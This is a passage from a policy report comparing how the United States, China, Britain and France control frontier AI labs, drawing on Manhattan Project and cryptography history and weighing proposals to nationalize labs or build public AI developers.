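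Cooperation would be voluntary in practice if a lab could refuse testing and still get the same contracts, export licenses and permits as its competitors. The June order doesn't guarantee this. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end a company's agreements over a certain "pattern of conduct", and an official could count a refusal as part of that pattern. This risk matters to all the leading American labs because each has at least one of the following: government customers, foreign users or a need for new data centers.

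## How do China and US allies handle AI developers?

China's leading AI startups are mostly private companies, but the government has many ways to influence them without owning them. US allies can't direct the American companies that make the best models they use. Britain and France are paying for computing and models of their own, which would soften the effects of another cutoff like the Fable 5 shutdown but would not replace the best American models.

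### How Beijing controls companies it doesn't own

Chinese leaders turned to AI after succeeding with state-led industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces their approach partly to 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced significantly. It also notes that they first thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance and factory automation. Private firms went on to build most of the best Chinese models, so officials have had to influence companies they don't run.

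The Communist Party has organizations inside many of these companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with three or more party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a private firm, the organization's formal role is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, not to run the business. There is very little public evidence of what these organizations do inside frontier labs. According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), only seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI profiled by The Wire China in February 2025 were party members: officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Membership is a weak measure of the party's influence, however, because a founder who isn't a member can still take instructions from people who are.

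Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. The assessment focuses on content, especially political content, so a model could pass even if it were dangerously good at hacking.

Officials can also use data and security reviews to stop a company later. In 2021 the regulator opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi listed in New York, then ordered app stores to remove its app. AI startups face similar scrutiny if they try to leave China. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

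Chinese officials can reward AI developers with cheap computing. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers China had built or announced by mid-2024. The Cairo Review reports that officials are pressing state-owned companies to expand their computing capacity, and that the current five-year plan covers leasing capacity and managing it nationally. US export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so a place in a state-backed data center is worth more to a Chinese lab than it would be to an American one. But there is no good public record of how much computing any one lab has received, or of officials withholding it from a lab that resisted them.

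### State money in the leading startups

In August 2026, WireScreen traced the owners of five independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). None began as a state-owned company.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the lab from his hedge fund and holds 81.6 percent of its Chinese company. A national AI fund holds only 0.28 percent, but it is the only outside investor with a vote under the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round. Although the fund can't outvote Liang, it may learn about the company's plans earlier than other parts of the government do.

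None of the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a government body. WireScreen traced the funds among them back to their own investors and found 18 government bodies that together indirectly hold 18.1 percent of the company. The largest is the national pension fund, with 7.4 percent. A pension fund may be investing only for the return, so the total probably overstates how much influence the state has through its shares.

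These percentages cover only the company registered in China. Venture investors often hold their shares in a parent company abroad, which usually publishes nothing unless it lists on a stock exchange. Large technology companies are also important investors. Tencent, which builds frontier models itself, has invested in all five startups.

### Keeping researchers and models in China

In May 2026 Chinese government agencies began requiring some AI staff at private firms to get approval before traveling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the employers. The article relies on anonymous sources, and the number of people affected is unknown.

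On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and banned exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes the details, which come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The catalogue sets three thresholds for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training
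- more than 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights
- abilities that rank among the world's top ten

China's proposed rules would ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defense. But foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and other online services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order against Fable 5, by contrast, blocked online use.

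Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would exceed the second threshold. The proposal exempts technology that is already public, so K3 would remain available, but its successor could need a license. So far the system has not stopped the leading labs from selling abroad. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them overseas. Public comment on the proposal closed on November 15.

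### Do Chinese labs supply the armed forces?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Contract awards give the best public view of how it works. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's CSET, studied 2,857 AI-related awards that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

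The PLA publishes detailed requests for bids, including some for systems that recognize people by their walk and for tools that make and detect deepfakes. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* suggests that the PLA gives this much detail to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defense industry.

The frontier labs' own role is harder to establish. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published Chinese military purchasing records that name the labs' models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility and requested support for "intelligent attack". A document from May required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work on a military network with no internet connection.

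These records are good evidence that the PLA wants the models but weak evidence that the labs supply them, because all of these developers have released open-weight models, which a military contractor can download and install without the developer's help. The PLA has used American technology in a similar way, and that does not make OpenAI a Chinese defense supplier. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence firm, judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

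The most direct evidence concerns Zhipu. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that the unit had a line of communication to Zhipu. They did not say what the visitors discussed, and identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

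The Cairo Review, writing before the House investigation ended, found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasted them with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few visits to one lab don't overturn that judgment. But a lack of evidence is less informative in China than in the United States, where journalists can sue for the Pentagon's records. Classified Chinese contracts also would not appear in the published notices.

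### Steering and seizure

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize its AI labs because it can already direct them in many other ways. Seizing the labs could also make them less valuable, since they depend on highly skilled engineers, contact with researchers abroad and the freedom to change plans quickly. A state-run lab might get all the computing power it needed and still fall behind because its best people had left and those who stayed had to wait for approvals.

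The evidence for this is indirect, since China has never taken over a frontier lab. Chinese policy documents stress better pay for researchers, movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials see the danger. DeepSeek's history also supports the argument, because the lab became a world leader on its founder's money. The travel restrictions are evidence against it, because Beijing imposed them to keep researchers in the country even though they could discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home.

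The Cairo Review lists conditions that might change Beijing's mind, including:

- an indispensable lab that resists official guidance
- a major safety or political incident
- a war or acute crisis over Taiwan
- an American breakthrough while China still depends on private firms with different aims

Even then, it predicts that officials would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and direct instructions, and would take formal ownership only if those failed.

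Critics in Washington think it hardly matters whether the Chinese government steers AI companies or owns them. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". According to a statement published by the select committee, a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Chinese Communist Party's national security laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon and win in one court, but a Chinese lab that refused a security agency would have no realistic hope of doing the same.

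The critics are right about sending secrets to a server in China. Liang owns 81.6 percent of DeepSeek, but that would not protect a foreign ministry's documents if Chinese intelligence demanded them. Their argument is weaker when a company runs a Chinese model on its own computers, as Airbnb does with Alibaba's Qwen in the United States, because its customers' questions never reach Alibaba. The model could still have biases or security flaws from its training.

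The distinction matters more for predicting what Chinese labs will do. A lab controlled by its founder can pursue customers, publish research and compete with other Chinese labs until an official intervenes, and it will probably improve faster than one that takes daily orders. Officials' power to compel cooperation is also not evidence that they have used it in a particular case.

According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the placement of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a lab's values limit the state. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Each government could misread the other and tighten control over its own labs in response to a takeover that has not happened.

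### What the Fable 5 shutdown meant for allies

The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI and produced the top 50 models in one index, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's study of whether other countries can become independent in AI. Most governments therefore use foreign models over the internet, and a foreign government can cut off their access.

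The Fable 5 order at first made no exceptions for US allies. Britain had helped review the model, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Washington published no criteria for the restriction. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

European leaders had little influence over the outcome. They met Trump and Amodei at a Group of Seven summit in France while the ban was in force. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the order there and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

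RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to see models early. Its deeper objection is to how Washington decides who gets access: the threshold in the June executive order is classified, so a country that loses access can't tell what it would have to change. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a published law that lets officials demand access to a model to evaluate it.

The shutdown was short, and the US government might never repeat it. American labs also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to lobby against another. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

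### What domestic computing and models can fix

A domestic data center would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of who owned the computers. Companies that used the model through large cloud platforms lost it too. A government needs a model it can legally keep running as well as a data center to run it in.

The affordable solution is to store an open-weight model and run it on computers under national control. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. They recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and regularly practicing the switch to the stored model. Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model.

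The fallback is improving fast. In July 2026 the British and American testing centers compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models, whose safeguards they had switched off. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April.

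The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this fallback has its own political risks. China's export rules could prevent future models from being released abroad. The US might also pressure users of Chinese models. The House chairmen want these models out of federal contract work, which could affect allied companies that supply the US government. A stored copy would still work after either decision but would gradually become outdated.

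Training a competitive model at home is much harder. A one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Even rich countries that spend heavily need American chips. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a planned five-gigawatt data center campus. The campus would be in a region where Iran has already struck Amazon's data centers.

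Woodward and Rogoyski compare allies' dependence on American AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains why allies want independence, but it understates the difficulty, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year while a navigation satellite can work for a decade or more.

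### Britain and France

Britain has no frontier lab of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Britain's influence comes mainly from its expertise in testing. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of its civilian technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. With the new name, the institute put more emphasis on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and formed closer ties with the Defence Ministry's scientists. RUSI sees the change as part of a wider trend toward treating AI as a security matter.

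The institute tests models with their developers' consent and can't block a release. Its tests still help Britain, because officials who understand a model's abilities can warn banks and hospitals before criminals use them. The tests also give American labs a reason to cooperate. But the Fable 5 order showed that a close relationship with a lab doesn't bind the lab's government.

The British government is also buying computing power, committing £2 billion to expand public capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of companies that includes the defense contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to build what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". With this much computing power, the model is more likely to be useful nationally than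 to rival Claude or ChatGPT.

France has its own AI developer, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the French military and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's defense AI agency oversees the work. Mistral has also worked since 2025 with Helsing, a German company that makes military software and drones.

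This gives France a protection that Britain lacks, because an American order could not switch off a Mistral model that already runs on the ministry's computers. Such an order could still restrict the chips Mistral needs to train its next model. In exchange, France gets a weaker model, since none of the 50 top-ranked models in the index was French. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral kept any limits on military use like the two that Anthropic defended.

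### The three approaches compared

| | United States | China | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private labs with no federal stake | Mostly founders and technology companies, with some state money | DeepMind belongs to Alphabet; Mistral is private, with a French state bank among its investors |
| Government access to models | Voluntary testing and defense contracts | Compulsory filing for public services, and broad powers to demand cooperation | Voluntary testing in Britain; EU powers to evaluate models; a French defense contract |
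| Control of release | No licensing law, but an export order blocked two models | Filing before public launch, and proposed export controls | Britain can't block a release; the EU can restrict a model in its own market |
| Military presence | Classified contracts, cleared engineers and part-time officers | The PLA seeks the labs' models; direct ties are mostly undocumented | Defense scientists work with Britain's testers; French forces use Mistral |

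The Chinese entries on military presence and access are the least certain, because outsiders can read the rules but rarely learn what officials ask of a lab in private.

American and Chinese officials can both stop a domestic lab from serving foreigners. Under the AI Act, European officials can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU market, but they can't make Washington or Beijing keep one available. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allies to negotiate lasting assurances from the United States, including published criteria, consultation before a restriction and exemptions for allied users. Such an agreement would have helped in June 2026, when there was time to consult about the reported flaw. It would be less dependable in an emergency, because a president who believed a model was about to cause serious harm would probably act before consulting allies.

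## What do earlier state-run technology projects show?

The best-known state-run technology project is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army oversaw the building of the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who want a single government AI program often cite it, though companies and universities did most of the work under contract and civilians directed the science. American officials had much less success controlling cryptography once private researchers began publishing their own methods in the 1970s. Frontier AI resembles both cases, because its chips are scarce physical goods, as bomb material was, but people can copy a released model as easily as encryption software.

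### How the Army ran the Manhattan Project

In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt told the Army to build and run plants to make nuclear material for the atomic bomb, set up a laboratory to design the weapon, and keep the whole project secure. That September the Army chose Leslie Groves, an engineer who had just overseen construction of the Pentagon, to lead the project. NNSA's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) recounts that he had hoped to command troops overseas and was furious about the assignment. Within two days he had acquired 1,250 tons of uranium and approved Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a production site.

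Groves answered to a committee chaired by Vannevar Bush, a civilian engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. The other members were a general and an admiral. Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant, attended every meeting.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American program at $1.83 billion and its peak workforce at about 125,000. Roughly two-thirds of the money went into building facilities, and only 8 percent went to all the scientific work. Oak Ridge received 60 percent of the money, largely for plants that separated the rare type of uranium a bomb needs from the common type.

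The Army hired companies to run these plants. Two chemical companies, Tennessee Eastman and Carbide and Carbon, each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Special Engineer Detachment* (2014). DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs.

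### The plan to put scientists in uniform

Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to serve as Army officers. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose as director, agreed at first. On January 30, 1943, Oppenheimer met Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he hoped to recruit from radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bacher later said they were "horrified" to learn that the laboratory would be military, as the historian Robert Seidel recounts in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*.

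They expected military control to cause friction and damage morale. Their main objection was that the whole laboratory would have to follow any order a superior officer gave on a scientific question. Oppenheimer warned Conant that without changes he would lose the radar physicists and probably others who had already agreed to come.

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out a compromise under which the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" while its staff did experimental studies. Once large and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, scientists and engineers would become officers, but no civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer would direct the science and be responsible for secrecy among the civilians. A military commander would be responsible for the soldiers, housing and keeping out trespassers, and the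 guards would enforce the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer considered necessary.

Bacher joined and submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. It never did, because Groves did not raise the matter again. Rabi stayed at MIT and advised from there. Even with the compromise, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came to Los Alamos, although some stayed away because their employers wouldn't release them.

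### Soldiers in the laboratory

The Army did get scientists in uniform, but most were junior. In May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment, which sent soldiers with technical skills to the Manhattan Project instead of into combat. By 1945 the unit had more than 3,000 members, about 1,800 of them at Los Alamos. Most of those at Los Alamos were engineers, and about 29 percent had college degrees, according to Seidel's *Scientists in uniform*. Their work ranged from bomb design to inventory. At Oak Ridge, some soldiers supervised civilians.

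These soldiers answered to both the laboratory and the Army. They often worked late in the laboratory and then had to get up at dawn for drill and inspection. Unlike civilian scientists, they couldn't bring their families. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, asked Groves to treat them better. Groves replied that a civilian had no business telling him about Army matters, and Kistiakowsky threatened to resign. In August 1944 the unit got a new commander, who let the laboratory's groups recommend soldiers for promotion.

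Military status did not prevent the soldiers from doing good technical work, and their discharge after the war left Los Alamos short of staff as a result. But the quarrels over drill and promotion support Bacher and Rabi's prediction of friction, and they happened while the senior scientists were still civilians.

Groves also practiced compartmentalization, telling people only what they needed to know for their own task. Oppenheimer had argued for an isolated laboratory whose scientists could talk freely among themselves, and he largely got one. But his deputy, Edward Condon, found the restrictions on contact with other sites so harmful that he quit.

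The physicist Richard Feynman supervised soldiers who fed numbers into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them, and by his account they began to work at night and invent better methods. This is one man's story about one group, but it is plausible that knowing the purpose helped, because people can't suggest better ways to reach a goal they don't know.

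The Soviet Union got many of the secrets anyway. Ord found that Soviet scientists learned from spies in 1943 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. They had already guessed in 1940 that an American project existed, because the names of prominent physicists had stopped appearing in journals.

### The fight over civilian control

As World War II ended, two lawyers working for the War Department drafted a bill to govern atomic energy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy, and serving military officers could have held both posts. Critics expected the administrator and deputy to dominate the commissioners. Scientists also objected to the bill's heavy penalties for revealing atomic information.

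May allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and Bush supported the bill. Condon and two other scientists from the project, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists went to Washington to lobby Congress and founded a national federation. The League of Women Voters and a large federation of labor unions backed them. May added a second day of hearings, and President Truman later withdrew his support for the bill.

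Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that called for five full-time civilian commissioners and much more freedom to share research. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Congress kept the civilian commission but rewrote the section on information, so that anything about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons was automatically secret from the moment it was conceived. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a role for the armed forces, and the final law created a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commissioners.

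Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. Bacher, who had refused to wear a uniform at Los Alamos, was one of the commission's first five members.

The scientists won civilian control of the program but lost on secrecy. Their victory was also limited because civilian custody of the bombs did not last. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the commission kept almost all the bombs under Truman, but that the military held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's time on. The armed forces still needed the president's authority to use them.

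The secrecy rules also cut off Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb and had wartime agreements about sharing the results. Britain later built its own bomb. Similarly, Britain's help in testing Fable 5 did not protect British users in June 2026.

### Laboratories the government owns and contractors run

The contract for Los Alamos became a model for government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the mission, and provides the funding. A university or company hires the staff, who are not federal employees, and manages the work for a fee. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories this way, including all three that design nuclear weapons.

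The arrangement lets a laboratory pay and hire more flexibly than a federal agency and the government change managers without closing the laboratory. After a series of security and management failures at Los Alamos, the department put the contract up for competition for the first time. A new company, with the University of California as one of its partners, took over in 2006. But few organizations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, which weakens the threat to replace a manager.

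These laboratories now partner with the AI companies. CSIS reports that a 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to work with industry on building AI models for science. The laboratories bring decades of experimental data and some of the world's most detailed physical simulations. CSIS also warns that a thief who breaks into a shared system to steal a company's AI secrets could appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, so the government might respond more forcefully than it would to commercial theft.

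### How the government lost control of cryptography

For much of the twentieth century, governments controlled almost all advanced cryptography. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key that unscrambles it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret code. British intelligence had found the same principle several years earlier, but keeping it secret only delayed its discovery by outsiders.

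According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, the NSA wanted authority over private cryptography research. In the early 1980s it settled for a voluntary system in which academics could send it papers before publishing them. AI labs now let the agency test their models under a similarly voluntary arrangement.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the next two attempts to control encryption. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed it, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access. The government also restricted exports by classing encryption products as munitions until 1996, so many companies sold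 weaker versions abroad.

By the mid-1990s foreign companies were selling their own strong encryption, and experts projected that American companies would lose billions of dollars. The Clinton administration loosened the rules in stages from 1996 and removed almost all limits on retail products in 1999. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warnings about lost global growth ended the plan for government-held keys. Kehl and her co-authors, who oppose such plans, give more credit to a broad political coalition.

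The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years, which may have helped the NSA. They became much harder to defend once foreign customers could buy equivalent products elsewhere. The order against Fable 5 had the same weakness if Anthropic was right that a Chinese model could produce the same exploit code.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Cryptography, 1976–99 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
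|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and money | Universities and companies, with government money | Government at first, then also universities and companies | Private labs and their investors |
| Scarce material | Uranium, and the plants to process it | None | Advanced chips |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Almost free | Almost free for anyone with the weights, but running the model takes chips |
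| Civilian uses | Very few at the time | Banking, online shopping, private messages | Uses across the economy |
| Goal of the government's effort | A working bomb before the war ended | Continued access to messages | Leadership, with no agreed finish line |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often name private industry's leading role in AI as a difference between the two. Money is a smaller obstacle to a government-run AI program. Ord puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, and Anthropic raised more than twice that in a single funding round. But spending on the project peaked at about 0.4 percent of the US economy, and the same share today would be more than $100 billion a year, so Congress could afford a very large AI program.

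Recruiting would be harder for a government AI project than it was for the Manhattan Project. The wartime government could draft young engineers, and a physicist who refused to join Los Alamos had no rival American bomb project to turn to. An AI researcher who dislikes the government's terms can work for another lab or move abroad. Bacher and Rabi won concessions during a world war, so today's leading researchers could probably win larger ones.

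The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is strongest on control of materials. By the end of World War II, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord points out that this control could not last, because low-grade ore is common. Advanced chips come from only a few companies, and buyers have to keep replacing them to stay at the frontier, which gives a government repeated chances to refuse a sale. But chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material, according to one of the works in Hatz's review.

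The comparison fails most clearly on copying. A spy who stole the bomb's design still needed a vast industry to make the fissile material, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a similar point about open-weight models, which spread cheaply. Government ownership of a lab would therefore do little to control a model already on thousands of computers, though it might help protect an unreleased one.

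A government monopoly on frontier AI would also take more away from the public than the nuclear monopoly did in 1946. There was no nuclear power industry then, so the Atomic Energy Act took almost nothing from ordinary businesses. By 1954 companies wanted to build reactors, and Congress changed the law to let them. A government that monopolized frontier AI would take over products that banks, hospitals and programmers already use.

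Finally, Groves had a goal that anyone could check, which was to build a bomb that exploded. "Superintelligence" has no agreed test, and a lab that reached some definition of it would keep improving its models. A state-run project makes more sense for a narrower task with a clear end, such as building a data center that can withstand the most capable foreign spies.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, disagrees that such differences will keep AI private. He argues that governments have established authority over every dual-use technology that changed the balance of power, and that AI is following the same path. Cryptography is a strong counterexample, because it mattered greatly to intelligence agencies and they still lost control of it. He argues more convincingly that a government with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on any company's terms. But having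 a copy doesn't let the government control who else uses the model.

### Lessons that carry over

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful despite their differences, since it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Some of what happened in the 1940s also had little to do with physics.

At Los Alamos, soldiers guarded the site while the civilian director decided which secrets they should protect. A government that wanted stronger protection for an AI lab could divide duties the same way, without putting a general in charge of training and releasing models. It would still need to decide how much the lab's staff could tell each other. Feynman's experience suggests that too much secrecy would slow the work. Such secrecy could also keep safety researchers from learning about a danger that another team had found.

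Emergency arrangements can outlast the emergency. The Army ran the atomic program for more than 16 months after Japan surrendered, and ending its control required a new law. The scientists who fought for that law were lucky to have unusual public standing and an opponent who had tried to rush the hearings. Congress could avoid relying on such luck by setting an end date and naming a civilian successor in any law that gave the military control of AI development.

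The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A government agency that built frontier models and also decided whether they were safe to use would have the same conflict of interest.

The Manhattan Project also shows how a country can misjudge a race. Its founders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale program. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British did so little spying to find out. Unlike that race, the one in AI has real competitors, since anyone can test the models that China's developers make. But it is much harder to know how far ahead a rival's secret work is, and officials who justify emergency powers by that threat should have to show Congress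 their evidence.

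## Should frontier AI labs be publicly owned?

A government can own AI labs outright, hold some of their shares, or build a new lab and leave the existing ones privately owned. Building a public lab is the easiest option to defend, because it would give officials another supplier without disrupting the companies that lead the field. Nationalizing a successful lab would be very expensive and could drive away the researchers who make it valuable. A minority stake would give the public some of the profits but very little say over what a lab builds.

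### Taking the labs without payment

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and treats control of it as a question of sovereignty, in which the public must prevail over a few "oligarchs". He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. People outside the labs can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, but Ackerman thinks the owners shouldn't stay in charge in either case.

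Outsiders don't know how dangerous the models are, which is a good reason to send in inspectors with legal powers to find out, but a weaker reason for public ownership. A state lab that trained the same model would run the same risk, so Ackerman also needs to show that officials would train more carefully or stop sooner.

Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm fewer people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal, as long as the bill leaves other laws in place. It is more troubling that a company is helping to choose the threshold for its own regulation.

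Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies, but the act no longer allows seizures, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it seizes. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", yet seizing them under a defense law could give their models to the same security agencies.

### Public laboratories if investors give up

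The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets reject them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, they argue that the two labs may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models also perform alike, which pushes down prices, and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Yet many people rely on the labs' products and would miss them if the companies collapsed.

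Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The research side would resemble a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Without shareholders, the labs could publish their methods, refuse advertising and stop repeating each other's costly training runs.

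Waiting for a collapse would make buying a lab much cheaper. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, more than four times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the whole federal research portfolio. But taxpayers would still have to cover the cost of training new models every year. And if free models were nearly as good, the government could download one instead of rescuing a lab.

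A rescue would still make sense if the labs' staff were worth keeping together, although they would face a very large pay cut. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Those labs are evidence that a state can build useful models, but not that it can lead the field. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed by December 2026, so the plan remains a contingency.

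### A public developer alongside private ones

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal proposed a public option for AI. The government would build data centers, organize its own data, hire AI experts and train models, while private labs would continue to operate.

One argument for government-owned AI models is that they would reduce dependence on a few companies. Elon Musk, for example, withheld his Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own models would be harder to pressure like this, and its experts could better judge what companies were selling. Even a model that only officials used would add some competition, because agencies could do the work themselves when companies offered poor terms.

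The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the case for a public model. Officials gave themselves six months to replace Claude. A good public model would have let them switch sooner and given them less reason to punish the company. But it would have come without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so anyone who values those limits would want Congress to write them into law first.

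Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate the private companies like public utilities. The United States once banned railroads from owning companies whose goods, such as coal, traveled on their tracks, because a railroad could overcharge those companies' rivals. A similar rule could separate cloud providers from model developers, which would affect Google most because it is both. Another rule would make companies serve all customers on equal terms. If it applied to labs, they could find it harder to turn away the Pentagon.

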